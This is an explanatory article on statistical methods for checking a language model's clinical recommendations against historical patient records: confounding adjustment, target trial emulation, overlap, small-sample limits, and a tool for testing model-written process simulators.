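In Fang and colleagues' mock consultation, the software searched 10,059 patients and returned the ten nearest to the 40-year-old man. Four of them had developed complications within five years, so it estimated his risk at 40%. The team gave no interval for this estimate, but one is easy to calculate. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p among n patients, the Wilson interval, is

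[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For four out of ten, the range is about 17% to 69%. Among all 10,059 patients, 26% developed a complication, which is well inside that range. The ten neighbours therefore don't show that this man's risk was above the clinic's average.

Using more neighbours would narrow the interval. If 40 of 100 patients had complications, for example, the interval would be 31% to 50%. But the hundredth-nearest patient is less like him than the tenth, and as the group grows, the estimate moves towards the clinic's overall rate of 26%. Fang and colleagues tried different group sizes and chose ten because it predicted complications best across the whole test set, but another size might work better for a particular patient.

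Always retrieving the ten nearest patients also produces ten matches, however distant they are. Setting a maximum distance instead gives an unusual patient few matches or none, and the check can then give no verdict. Fang and colleagues accept that their model should flag such patients as outside its scope.

The 40% estimate is also a forecast, not a comparison of treatments. In the demonstration, the doctor used the story of the 59-year-old, who had started insulin and avoided complications, to persuade the younger man to do the same. The doctor could equally have picked someone who did badly. Fang and colleagues suggest that tools like theirs may need less validation than other risk models because they report what happened to similar people and do not predict what will happen. This seems wrong, since a patient who agrees to insulin because of those ten people is relying on them as a prediction.

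### Precision cohorts

In *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics*, Ng, Kartoun and colleagues (2021) combined several of these methods and did compare treatments. They used records of about 2.5 million patients from a health care provider in Massachusetts to study high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and high cholesterol. They used decision points, rather than patients, as their unit of analysis. A decision point was a visit at which the disease was not under control and the doctor could have changed the treatment. They described the patient's condition using information from before the visit, and used a later test to determine whether the disease had come under control.

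For one patient with high blood pressure, the search began with about 733,000 decision points. Exact matching on current drugs and a few features from treatment guidelines left 130,000. The team then used a learned distance measure to select the closest 15,000, called the "precision cohort". They chose the cohort size by comparing cases in which doctors had changed the treatment with cases in which they had not. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation. These standardized differences were bigger in larger cohorts, so the team looked for a cohort that was large enough but still well balanced.

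The software then grouped the cohort by what the doctor had done next and compared each choice with leaving the treatment unchanged. It considered only drugs that the guidelines accept, and the same restriction would also suit a check on a language model. At least one option was followed by significantly better control than no change in 75% of decision points for high blood pressure, 74% for diabetes and 85% for high cholesterol.

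This doesn't mean that three-quarters of patients were getting the wrong treatment. Doctors left the drugs unchanged at 81% of the blood pressure visits, sometimes perhaps for good reasons that are missing from the records. The data didn't include doses, so doubling a dose counted as no change. The 733,300 decision points also came from only 157,942 patients, so a cohort of 15,000 decision points holds less independent evidence than its size suggests. When the team tested the method on a visit, they removed that visit from the case base, but this would leave in the same patient's other visits, including later ones.

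Common treatments dominated the data. Exact matching produced 32,656 groups for high blood pressure, and 70% had fewer than five decision points. In a pilot, doctors tried the diabetes and blood pressure versions during visits. Ng and colleagues did not report whether patients did better, and they call for a prospective evaluation.

In *Deriving Treatment Decision Support From Dutch Electronic Health Records*, Pinho, Meijer and de Graaf (2024) repeated the method with family doctors' records of 11,490 people with type 2 diabetes. They found 17,328 decision points based on HbA1c, about a tenth of the number in the American diabetes data. Only ten exact-match groups had more than 200 decision points, compared with 75 in Massachusetts. The software ran without difficulty, but few differences between treatments were statistically significant, and the team estimated that it would need at least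 ten times as much data. The learned distance raised the accuracy of predictions only from 0.606 to 0.613, where 1 is perfect.

Pinho and colleagues also ran the analysis with fasting glucose as the measure of success. By HbA1c, 58% of patients who went from no treatment to metformin, the usual first drug for diabetes, had their disease under control at follow-up, compared with 44% of those whose treatment stayed the same. By fasting glucose, the figures were 17% for metformin and 23% for no change. These figures cover all patients rather than matched ones, so they don't measure metformin's effect. But a check that relied on them would have supported a recommendation to start metformin if it used HbA1c and opposed it if it used fasting glucose.

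## Estimating the outcome of the proposed action

Once a search has found comparable cases, preferring the treatment that was followed by fewer deaths is fair only if doctors assigned treatments at random.

### Confounding in 1,000 cases

Suppose a language model recommends action A for a severely ill patient, and the hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same illness. Some of them received A, and the rest received standard care.

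| Patients | Action A | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| 600 mild cases | 5 deaths among 100 (5%) | 50 deaths among 500 (10%) |
| 400 severe cases | 90 deaths among 300 (30%) | 40 deaths among 100 (40%) |
| All 1,000 | 95 deaths among 400 (23.75%) | 90 deaths among 600 (15%) |

Mild and severe patients both died less often with A than with standard care. The overall death rate in the bottom row is higher with A because doctors gave it to 75% of the severe patients and only 17% of the mild ones, so most of the people who received it were already at high risk of dying. A check that used only that row would reject A.

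Severity is a confounder here because it affects both which treatment patients receive and how likely they are to die. The crude death rate is E[Y | A = a], the average among people who received a, but the check needs E[Y(a) | X].

### Correcting for severity

The simplest correction is stratification. It compares patients within each severity group, then combines the groups in the proportions found in the whole population:

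E[Y(a)] = Σₓ P(X = x) × E[Y | A = a, X = x].

If everyone received A, the estimated death rate would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. If everyone received standard care, it would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. After correction, the estimated death rate is therefore 7 percentage points lower with A.

The patient in question is severely ill, though, so the relevant comparison is 30% with 40%. The 95% margin of error for that difference is

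1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ] = 1.96 × √[ 0.3 × 0.7/300 + 0.4 × 0.6/100 ] ≈ 0.11.

With a difference of 10 points and a margin of about 11, A might lower the death rate by as much as 21 points or raise it by as much as 1, so even the corrected check is inconclusive for this patient. Across all 1,000 patients, the difference is 7 points with a margin of about 5, which is fairly good evidence that A helps on average. A doctor could reasonably rely on that average, but only by assuming that A works about as well in severe cases as in mild ones.

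Stratification and the other methods below share three assumptions:

- Past patients who received "A" received the same thing that the model now recommends, including the dose and timing. Statisticians call this consistency.
- Within each group, no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. (If one did, the corrected figure is still confounded, and a sensitivity analysis can only estimate how much that might matter.)
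- Doctors used both treatments in every group, which is the overlap condition.

Adjusting for anything the treatment has already changed, such as blood pressure measured after a vasopressor, would remove part of its effect.

Stratification needs no further assumptions, but it becomes impractical as the number of features grows and the groups shrink. Matching copes somewhat better. It pairs each of the n₁ patients who received A with a similar patient who did not, and averages the differences in outcome:

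(1/n₁) Σ [ yᵢ − y(match of i) ].

In the example, 300 severe patients received A but only 100 received standard care. If each of those 100 can be matched with three patients who received A, the expected death rate is 32.5% in the comparison group and 23.75% for A, a difference of 8.75 points. If each can be matched only once, 200 of the patients who received A go unmatched, and the expected difference falls to 7.5 points. These differences are not the same as the 7 points above because they describe different mixtures of mild and severe patients. Each is correct for its own mixture, so someone has to decide which mixture the question is about.

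Ng and colleagues chose matching for their precision cohorts because it resembles the way doctors pick out similar patients. Their balance check pooled every kind of treatment change, so it cannot show whether patients who received a particular drug were similar to those whose treatment did not change.

Inverse probability weighting keeps every patient but counts some more heavily than others. Each patient's weight is one divided by the chance that someone like them would receive the treatment they got:

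Ê[Y(a)] = (1/n) Σ 1{Aᵢ = a} × yᵢ / P(A = a | xᵢ),

where 1{Aᵢ = a} equals 1 for patients who received a and 0 for everyone else. A mild patient had a one-in-six chance of receiving A, so each mild patient who did counts as six people. Severe patients had a three-in-four chance, so each counts as 4/3. The weighted deaths are 5 × 6 + 90 × 4/3 = 150 per 1,000, or 15%. The same calculation for standard care gives 50 × 1.2 + 40 × 4 = 220 per 1,000, or 22%. Weighting requires a correct model of how doctors choose treatments. It is also unstable when a treatment is rare, since a patient who had a 1% chance of receiving it counts as 100 people.

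Outcome regression instead models what happens to patients. The software fits a formula m(a, x) that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the circumstances, then averages its predictions over everyone:

Ê[Y(a)] = (1/n) Σ m(a, xᵢ).

A formula that allows a separate death rate for each of the four groups again gives 15% and 22%. A simpler formula might assume that A changes everyone's risk by the same amount. Fitted to these records, it estimates that A reduces the risk of death by 7.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The software would then report a clear benefit for the severe patient, even though stratification was inconclusive. The added certainty comes entirely from assuming that A helps mild and severe patients equally.

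Doubly robust estimation combines the two models. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the formula as

We can estimate the average outcome of taking action a from n past cases as Ê[Y(a)] = (1/n) Σ m(a, xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ 1{Aᵢ = a} × [ yᵢ − m(a, xᵢ) ] / P(A = a | xᵢ), where xᵢ describes case i, Aᵢ is the action taken, yᵢ is the observed outcome, m(a, xᵢ) is the predicted outcome under action a, and P(A = a | xᵢ) is the probability of taking action a given xᵢ. The first term averages the predictions over all cases. The second corrects that average using the prediction errors in cases where action a was taken, dividing each error by the probability of taking that action.

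The first part is the regression estimate, and the second corrects it using the weighted prediction errors. Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 23.75% death rate for everyone who receives A. It then predicts 18.75 deaths too many among the 100 mild patients and 18.75 too few among the 300 severe patients. Weighted by 6 and 4/3, these errors sum to −112.5 + 25 = −87.5 deaths per 1,000 patients. The corrected estimate is 23.75% − 8.75% = 15%, which is right despite the poor outcome model because the weights are correct.

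The method also works if the outcome model is right but the software wrongly gives everyone a 40% chance of receiving A. The prediction errors in each group then add up to zero, and the estimate stays at 15%. If both models are wrong in these ways, the prediction errors still add up to zero, but the estimate is 23.75%, the same as the crude rate. *Learning Causal Effects From Observational Data in Healthcare* also describes targeted maximum likelihood estimation, a variant that uses the propensity scores to update the outcome predictions before averaging them. Neither version can correct for severity if nobody recorded it.

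### Designing the analysis as a trial

Even a good estimator gives a wrong answer if the analysis includes the wrong patients or starts follow-up at the wrong time. Target trial emulation is meant to prevent such mistakes by designing the analysis as if it were a randomised trial. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two steps. Researchers first write a protocol for the trial they would like to run, specifying who is eligible, which treatment strategies to compare, how to assign patients, how long to follow them, which outcome to measure, which effect to estimate and how to analyse the data. They then find the closest equivalent of each part in the records, and adjust for confounders because they cannot assign treatments at random.

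In a trial, patients qualify, receive their assignment and begin follow-up at practically the same moment, called time zero. Records contain no such moment, so the analyst has to choose one. A bad choice can create immortal time bias, which made a useless drug look lifesaving in the earlier example of 100 patients. Hansford and colleagues describe a study that analysed a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. It reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events such as deaths occur in two groups, with values below 1 favouring the treatment. When time zero was set wrongly, the hazard ratio was 0.56 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.64), an apparently large benefit. When the researchers copied the timing of a real trial, it was 1.12 (0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with that trial's result. The first interval was narrow, so a doctor could not have detected the error from the statistics.

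*Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness* identifies two common versions of this mistake. Some analysts count patients as treated from admission even if they received the drug days later. Others exclude the days before treatment from the treated group's follow-up but include the early days, which are often the most dangerous, in the untreated group's. Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

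Including people who already take a drug causes a related problem. An observational study found less heart disease among women taking hormone therapy after menopause, but a later randomised trial found more among women assigned to start it. Women harmed soon after starting the therapy were less likely to be among the current users. Other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who did not, and found an increased risk similar to the trial's. If a model recommends starting a drug, the comparable cases are therefore patients who were about to start it, not long-term users.

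Some actions can't be identified at time zero at all. The vasopressor question in the previous section compared norepinephrine within one hour with fluids alone for three hours. When blood pressure first falls below the limit, nobody has received the drug, so every patient's record fits both strategies. Hansford and colleagues explain a method called clone-censor-weight for such cases:

1. The software makes two copies of each patient and assigns one to each strategy.
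2. It stops following a copy when the patient's treatment departs from the assigned strategy. If the drug starts after 40 minutes, the "fluids" copy ends there. If an hour passes without the drug, the "early drug" copy ends.
3. It gives more weight to the remaining copies that resemble the ones it removed, because doctors start the drug sooner in sicker patients.

A patient who dies untreated after 20 minutes counts as a death under both strategies, so the death doesn't unfairly favor either one. The third step needs records of how each patient's condition changed during those hours, which many databases lack.

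Even careful projects can start measuring outcomes at different times for the two groups they compare. Ng and colleagues judged blood pressure control by the first reading after the visit, but for patients whose drugs had changed they ignored readings from the first two weeks. This gave new drugs time to work, but patients whose treatment stayed the same could have had less time for their blood pressure to settle, which may have made changing treatment look somewhat better than it was.

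### Agreement with real trials

The best-known test of trial emulation is RCT-DUPLICATE. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's attempt to reproduce 32 drug trials, 30 finished and two still running, using data from three US insurance databases. For each trial, the team wrote a protocol, confirmed the data could support it, and registered it publicly before comparing outcomes. They then used propensity scores to match patients on more than 100 characteristics.

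The team classified half of the emulations as close and half as loose, depending on how well the insurance data could reproduce each trial's design. They made this split after seeing the results, so the comparison between the two groups is exploratory.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 | 16 close | 16 loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
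| Same conclusion on statistical significance, in full or in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference between the estimates no larger than chance would explain | 75% | 88% | 69% |

For the last measure, the team divided the difference between the two estimates by their combined standard error:

z = (θ_trial − θ_database) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_database),

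and counted any value between −1.96 and 1.96 as agreement. Imprecise studies pass this test easily. In a trial of a kidney disease drug, the hazard ratio was 0.61. The database estimate of 0.80 counted as agreement even though its interval ran from 0.52 to 1.26, too wide to show whether the drug helped. The correlation of 0.82 is also somewhat fragile, because removing one or two unusual trials moved it to between 0.44 and 0.86.

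Adjustment usually helped. In an osteoporosis trial, the treatment cut fractures substantially, with a hazard ratio of 0.59. The crude database comparison gave 1.08, which would have suggested no benefit, and adjustment moved it to 0.72. Across the 30 pairs with a pooled database result, the published figures show that adjustment brought the estimate closer to the trial's in 21 and moved it further away in eight. (In the remaining pair it made no difference.)

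For a single decision, the spread of the differences matters more than the correlation. The trial and database estimates were almost identical on average, but 95% of the individual differences should lie between −0.38 and 0.39 on the logarithmic scale. If a trial's hazard ratio is 0.80, a database study of the same question could easily give one anywhere from about 0.54 to 1.17. Some of that spread is chance, which affects trials too. Two trials of the same anticoagulant, with nearly identical designs, gave hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12.

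A database study can disagree with a trial without being wrong. In a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, while the database study found 1.13, with a confidence interval entirely above 1. Some trial patients had to stop their usual medication when they joined, which may have made them temporarily worse. The database study compared people starting treatments in ordinary practice, which may be the more useful comparison for a doctor. Wang and Schneeweiss acknowledge that they cannot easily separate the effects of such differences in the study question from confounding and chance.

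A secondary analysis, *Design differences explain variation in results*, traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials: treatment that began in hospital, a requirement that patients stop their usual medication, and drugs that took a long time to work. Hospital treatment is the most worrying for safety-critical decisions. Insurance claims do not record drugs given in hospital, so the emulations began follow-up after discharge and missed anyone who had already died. A hospital's own records can reduce this problem if the recorded times are accurate.

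A separate team, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), extended the comparison well beyond RCT-DUPLICATE. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between the paired effect estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close emulations. The two estimates differed by no more than chance could explain in 79% of all pairs and 87% of close ones. In 17% of pairs, however, the relative effect in the emulation was less than 0.70 times or more than 1.43 times the trial's.

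In nearly all of these pairs, the researchers could have known the trial's result before they designed the emulation, and that knowledge can influence design choices, even unintentionally. The review cites earlier work on 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those observational studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, but they did not explicitly emulate trials, so better design might have prevented some of the error.

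To address this problem, the RCT-DUPLICATE team predicted the results of seven trials that had not finished. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) gives results for six of them. Four predictions fell inside the trial's interval. In a diabetes trial, the team predicted no difference between treatments (1.01), but the trial found one (0.79). In a trial of anticoagulants, they predicted the right direction but underestimated the effect (0.67 predicted, 0.44 found), although they had rated the emulation as close. Six trials are too few to establish a success rate, but these results are the most relevant to a historical check because it must also be made before the outcome is known.

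### Analyses run in minutes

An automated check could apply any of these estimators in seconds. Ng and colleagues' software produced a patient's report with a few seconds of processing, but doctors and data scientists had already defined, tested and revised the analysis for each disease over several rounds. RCT-DUPLICATE's emulations took from 2017 to 2022. Its team chose trials that its data seemed able to reproduce, but a language model can recommend actions that the hospital's records describe badly.

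The agreement rates for close emulations are therefore too optimistic for studies that nobody has designed by hand. The loose emulations are a better guide, although experts designed those too. Ordinary observational studies may be even closer to what an unsupervised program would produce. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 reviews, found little difference from trials on average, but "extreme" differences in 43.2% of comparisons and statistically significant differences in opposite directions in 17.6%. Some of the observational studies deliberately examined different kinds of patients from those in the trials, so not every difference was an error.

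It is unclear whether a language model could also design the analysis. *Large Language Models as Co-Pilots for Causal Inference in Medical Studies* (Alaa, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) describes giving GPT-4 a published study that had linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to a lower risk of cancer. Later trials found no such effect, and critics traced the error to a badly chosen time zero, the point at which follow-up starts. GPT-4 found a plausible flaw when the researchers asked it to look for immortal time bias, but without such cues its responses were typically generic. Current models are far more capable and may need less prompting, but a few demonstrations on famous mistakes provide little evidence of how often any model would catch a new one.

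Human corrections don't reliably solve the problem either. After Li and colleagues provided clarifications, their best system fixed 19 faulty sets of patients but introduced errors into 11 correct ones. Reviewers would need to check the patients again after every revision, preferably before anyone sees the outcomes, so that a welcome result can't influence the choice of design.

A hospital could do the slow work in advance for the actions that models recommend most often. Experts would write the protocol for early vasopressors, say, and the software would fill in the details of each new patient. The webinar describes a way to test such a protocol, called "benchmark, expand, calibrate". Researchers first emulate a finished trial on a similar question and measure how far the database estimate θ* differs from the trial's result θ:

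θ*₁ = θ₁ + ξ₁.

The researchers then run the same design on the new question and examine how the answer would change if its error ξ₂ were similar to ξ₁, after allowing for differences in precision. Verifying that similarity requires a second trial. When they tried the method on two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, one of injections and one of tablets, the scaled error in the first was +0.10 with weighting and −0.12 with matching. Both errors were small, but because their signs differed, the two corrections would have moved the second estimate in opposite directions.

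When no protocol has been prepared for a question, a quick analysis is better treated as a reason to look further than as grounds for overruling the model or the doctor. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) points out that the trial itself was the decisive test in RCT-DUPLICATE, and most recommendations that need a historical check have no trial to compare with. The evidence is most limited for emergencies, since only two of the 106 pairs in the 2026 review came from intensive care. The comparisons with trials also concern average effects across whole study populations, so even excellent agreement would not show that an estimate is right for a smaller group, such as the severe patients in the example.

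## When there are too few comparable cases

In the worked example of 1,000 patients, 400 severe cases were too few to show whether the proposed action would help a severely ill patient. A search for cases similar to one patient usually finds far fewer than 400, and sometimes all of them received the same treatment.

In the second situation there is no overlap. Overlap requires the propensity score, e(x), to satisfy

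0 < e(x) < 1

for every kind of patient the estimate covers. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, explain why analysts usually need a stricter version, in which e(x) stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η, such as 0.1. The variance of an estimate depends on the average of Var[Y(a) | X = x] / e(x). A kind of patient therefore adds 50 times as much to this part of the variance if 1% of them receive the action as it would if half of them did.

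Sometimes a rule removes overlap completely. If a hospital's protocol gives norepinephrine to everyone whose blood pressure falls below a limit, ten more years of records won't add any untreated patients below that limit to compare. *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (2018) names decision-support software as another possible cause. If doctors always followed a language model's advice, later records would contain no cases treated differently, and nobody could use those records to check the advice.

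### How a large archive becomes small

Suppose a hospital has 60,000 past cases and matches patients exactly on ten yes-or-no features. The features define 1,024 groups, which would hold about 59 cases each if patients were spread evenly. If doctors chose the proposed action 2% of the time, the average group would contain about one patient who received it, and roughly 30% of groups would contain none. Twenty features define 1,048,576 groups, so at least 94% would be empty. Real patients cluster in common combinations of features, so unusual patients have even fewer matches than these averages, while patients with common combinations have more.

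Using fewer features would make the groups larger, but it could leave out the reasons doctors had for choosing the treatment. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a conflict between assuming no hidden confounding and assuming overlap. Each added feature makes hidden confounding less likely but makes the treatment easier to predict, and a perfectly predictable treatment has no overlap. They prove that if strict overlap holds with η = 0.1, no program can guess from the features which treatment patients received with more than 90% accuracy. Hospitals can therefore check for overlap by testing how well a program guesses the treatment. If it is right 99% of the time, many patients had almost no chance of receiving the other treatment.

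They also limit how different the two groups of patients can be. If half the patients received the action, η is 0.1, and the p features are independent and scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between the groups is at most

2.67 / √p

standard deviations. That is 0.84 for ten features but only 0.08 for 1,000. Medical features are correlated, so the real limit is looser.

Even very large archives can have too few similar patients. In their test for false findings, Callahan and colleagues dropped 97 of the 234 unrelated drug-outcome pairs on one reference list because fewer than 100 of Stanford's 3.1 million patients had taken the drug. In *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network*, Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues (2016) used 11 databases with records of 250 million people to list the drugs that patients took, in order, over three years of treatment.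 The sequence was unique for 24% of patients with high blood pressure, 11% of those with depression and 10% of those with diabetes. A check on a patient's next drug would not need such an exact match, but earlier drugs often matter to that choice.

Overlap also shrinks when the action is a treatment that patients must continue for years. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes an analysis that kept only people with more than a 1% chance of receiving either treatment. Poor overlap was still a serious problem at five years of follow-up, but it was milder at one year because more people were still on the treatment they had started.

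### How many cases are enough

Suppose the search finds n patients who received the action, and none of them came to harm. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of about

3 / n.

After 300 clean cases, the risk could still be as high as 1%. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need 3,000 clean cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that this "rule of three" also works for subgroups. If only 40 of the 300 patients were over 80, the limit for that group would be 7.5%.

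*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using the rule of three only for samples above 30, and checking how carefully and for how long anyone looked for harm. If the records contain only half of the harms, for example, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

If a harm also happens without the action, a study of past cases needs a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a planned study of whether the painkiller methoxyflurane damages the liver. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the upper limit on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected some patients to have liver problems regardless of the drug, so they added a group who had received other painkillers.

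Comparing two groups takes many more cases. The number needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ and p₀ are the death rates with and without the action. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that a real difference of this size would be statistically significant four times out of five. To detect a rise in deaths from 10% to 12%, a check needs about 3,800 cases per group. Adding untreated patients helps only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number of them, the check would need about 2,100 patients who received the action.

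By the same formula, a comparison within one of the groups of 59 patients, split evenly between two treatments, could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the new rate was about 40% or higher. A check in so small a group could miss a large increase, so it would be a mistake to show the doctor a result of "no significant difference" as reassurance.

### Actions without precedent

A language model can recommend something that nobody in the case base has tried. The model may have combined findings that few doctors have read together and found the best option available, or it may have proposed something doctors avoid because they know it is dangerous. For example, a hospital's records probably contain very few patients with past angioedema who took lisinopril, and so very few who were harmed by it. Because a search can find no cases for either the model's most valuable proposals or its most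 dangerous ones, an empty result is not evidence for or against a proposal. If thousands of comparable patients could have received the treatment and none did, a reviewer has good reason to ask why, but the absence of cases only shows what earlier doctors believed.

Actions with few precedents are in some ways worse than actions with none, because the check can still calculate a death rate for them. Suppose 20% of patients die whichever treatment they receive. A treatment given to only five patients has a 33% chance of showing no deaths. Among ten such treatments, there is a 98% chance that at least one shows no deaths. A program that selects for the lowest death rate will then pick a rare treatment that is no better than the usual one.

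*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* describes the same problem in choosing among 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. One program always chose the combination with the best estimated outcome. For 91.8% of recorded decisions, its probability of choosing the treatment the doctor had chosen differed by a factor of more than 20 from the estimated probability that doctors would choose it. Another program picked the best of eight proposals from a language model trained to imitate doctors, and differences that large occurred in only 47% to 48% of decisions. The two programs had similar estimated outcomes, so staying closer to past practice seems to have sacrificed little here. However, imitating doctors does not guarantee enough past cases for every proposal, and it makes the model less likely to propose a new and better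 treatment.

Doses need a separate test, because a common drug can have an unprecedented dose. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026), whose application is in finance, sets out three steps:

1. Predict the usual dose from the circumstances.
2. Estimate how widely actual doses vary around that prediction.
3. Calculate the chance of a dose in the proposed range, and flag it if the chance is very small.

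If doses for patients like this one are normally distributed with a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 2, only about one in 400 of these patients would receive between 15.5 and 16.5 units. A check could then warn the doctor that its estimate for 16 units relies almost entirely on patients who received smaller doses.

### Simulators and inputs that never varied

When comparable past cases are missing, a simulator can produce a result for an action that nobody has taken, and language models can now write such simulators. Developers usually test a simulator by running it on past inputs and comparing its results with what happened. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can pass this test and still answer what-if questions wrongly.

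In one example, every applicant at a loan office took exactly one day to complete a form. A model-written simulator ignored the recorded durations and always used one day. It reproduced every recorded outcome because all the recorded durations were the same. When researchers tested what would have happened if an applicant had finished in one second, the simulated result was a full day late. The error could also affect other applicants waiting for the same staff.

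Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built a software library called Vouch to catch such errors one question at a time:

1. A language model turns the question into a structured change, such as "one technician is unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00". Vouch checks that the people, times and steps exist in the process.
2. Vouch runs the simulator on the unchanged records, and the results must match history exactly.
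3. Vouch then makes small changes of the same kind and tests whether the results respond as the written rules require. If another applicant's form takes an hour longer, that applicant's results must change, but nothing earlier may. If a technician is away, that technician may not start a task.
4. Vouch stores each failure and declines later questions that depend on the same kind of change. It releases an answer only if at least one relevant test has passed and none has failed.

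None of these tests requires knowing the right answer. To measure how well the tests worked, the researchers computed correct answers with separate simulators, which they had checked independently. The main results cover 62 programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 7,056 pairings of a program with a question.

| Check | Share of pairings with a released answer | Wrong answers released |
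|---|---|---|
| No added check | 90.0% | 277 |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 |
| History check and general tests | 84.9% | 205 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Refusing at random at the same rate would have let through about 246 wrong answers, so Vouch did not succeed just by answering less often. General tests, which changed inputs without regard to the question, barely improved on the history check.

Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 were to questions about routing probabilities, which determine the path a case takes through the process. These probabilities had never varied in the records. In one question, all six loan simulators from one platform predicted that a case would finish after about 13 hours, as it originally had, but the right answer was about 58 hours.

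Vouch also rejected 430 of 6,075 correct answers (7.1%). It was useful only where the programs made errors of this kind, and one platform produced 202 of the 207 wrong answers that passed the history check. Programs from a coding agent and programs in the manufacturing domain made no errors, so Vouch added nothing in either case. When the researchers changed the rules by adding one worker, every program failed the history check and Vouch released no answers. In that test, a different check compared each program's answer with one that a language model gave after reading the rules. It kept 47.4% of the answers, none of them wrong.

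The four domains were manufacturing, IT operations, loan applications and pharmacy workflow. All are mostly operational, and the pharmacy questions concern queues and staff, not what a drug does to a patient. These processes have written rules for what must follow from a change, but no such rules exist for a patient in septic shock. A similar test could confirm that a medical simulator responds when the dose changes, but not that the response has the right size or even the right direction.

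### Ways to get more from few cases

The simplest remedy is to accept less similar patients. Callahan and colleagues sometimes searched the records while interviewing the doctor, so that they could suggest looser criteria if few patients qualified. A larger group narrows the interval, but its average is less relevant to the patient. Suppose the true death rate among closely similar patients is 10%. An estimate from 25 of them has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Widening the group to 400 patients reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points. But if the wider group's true death rate is 5 points higher, the typical total error is √(1.5² + 5²) ≈ 5.2 points. The estimate is then hardly more accurate than before, although its interval is much narrower.

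Partial pooling is a compromise. It estimates the effect in a small group as a weighted average of that group's own result and the overall result. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, says this can make subgroup estimates more precise, and cites a trial of a diabetes drug that used it to compare regions of the world. In its simplest form,

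estimate = w × (group result) + (1 − w) × (overall result), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where σ is the standard error of the group's result and τ is how much true effects vary between groups.

In the earlier example, the action reduced deaths by 10 percentage points among severe patients, with a standard error of about 5.6, and by 7 points overall. If true effects typically vary by 3 points between groups (τ = 3), the pooled estimate for severe patients is 7.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 12.9, and the check would favour the action. If they vary by 10 points (τ = 10), the estimate is 9.3 and the interval just includes zero. (Both intervals treat the overall result as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.) The result of the check therefore depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a few groups.

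Partial pooling also assumes that nobody had reason to expect a particular group to respond differently. The FDA's counterexample is a cancer drug that should work better in patients whose tumours carry its molecular target. For safety checks, a small group that is unusually easy to harm is more worrying. If the software pooled patients who have had angioedema with everyone else who took lisinopril, it would pull their high rate of swelling towards the low overall rate. Known dangers like this one should be handled separately from the pooling.

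A hospital with too few comparable cases can use data from other hospitals without loosening its criteria. Callahan and colleagues used national insurance claims for four of their 83 completed consultations because Stanford had too few patients. When they repeated some analyses on two claims databases, the results agreed with Stanford's for 40 of 59 outcomes (68%) in one and 39 of 53 (74%) in the other. Two results could disagree because only one was statistically significant, so smaller samples may explain part of the disagreement.

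Combining sites can also create misleading overlap. Hripcsak and colleagues found that hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure drug in the United States, was absent from their British data. If a hospital pooled American and British records, the pool would include patients with and without the drug, but everyone who took it would be American. Differences between the countries' patients or health services could then look like effects of the drug. The FDA recommends examining the quality, relevance and age of outside data, and any changes in standard care, before borrowing from them.

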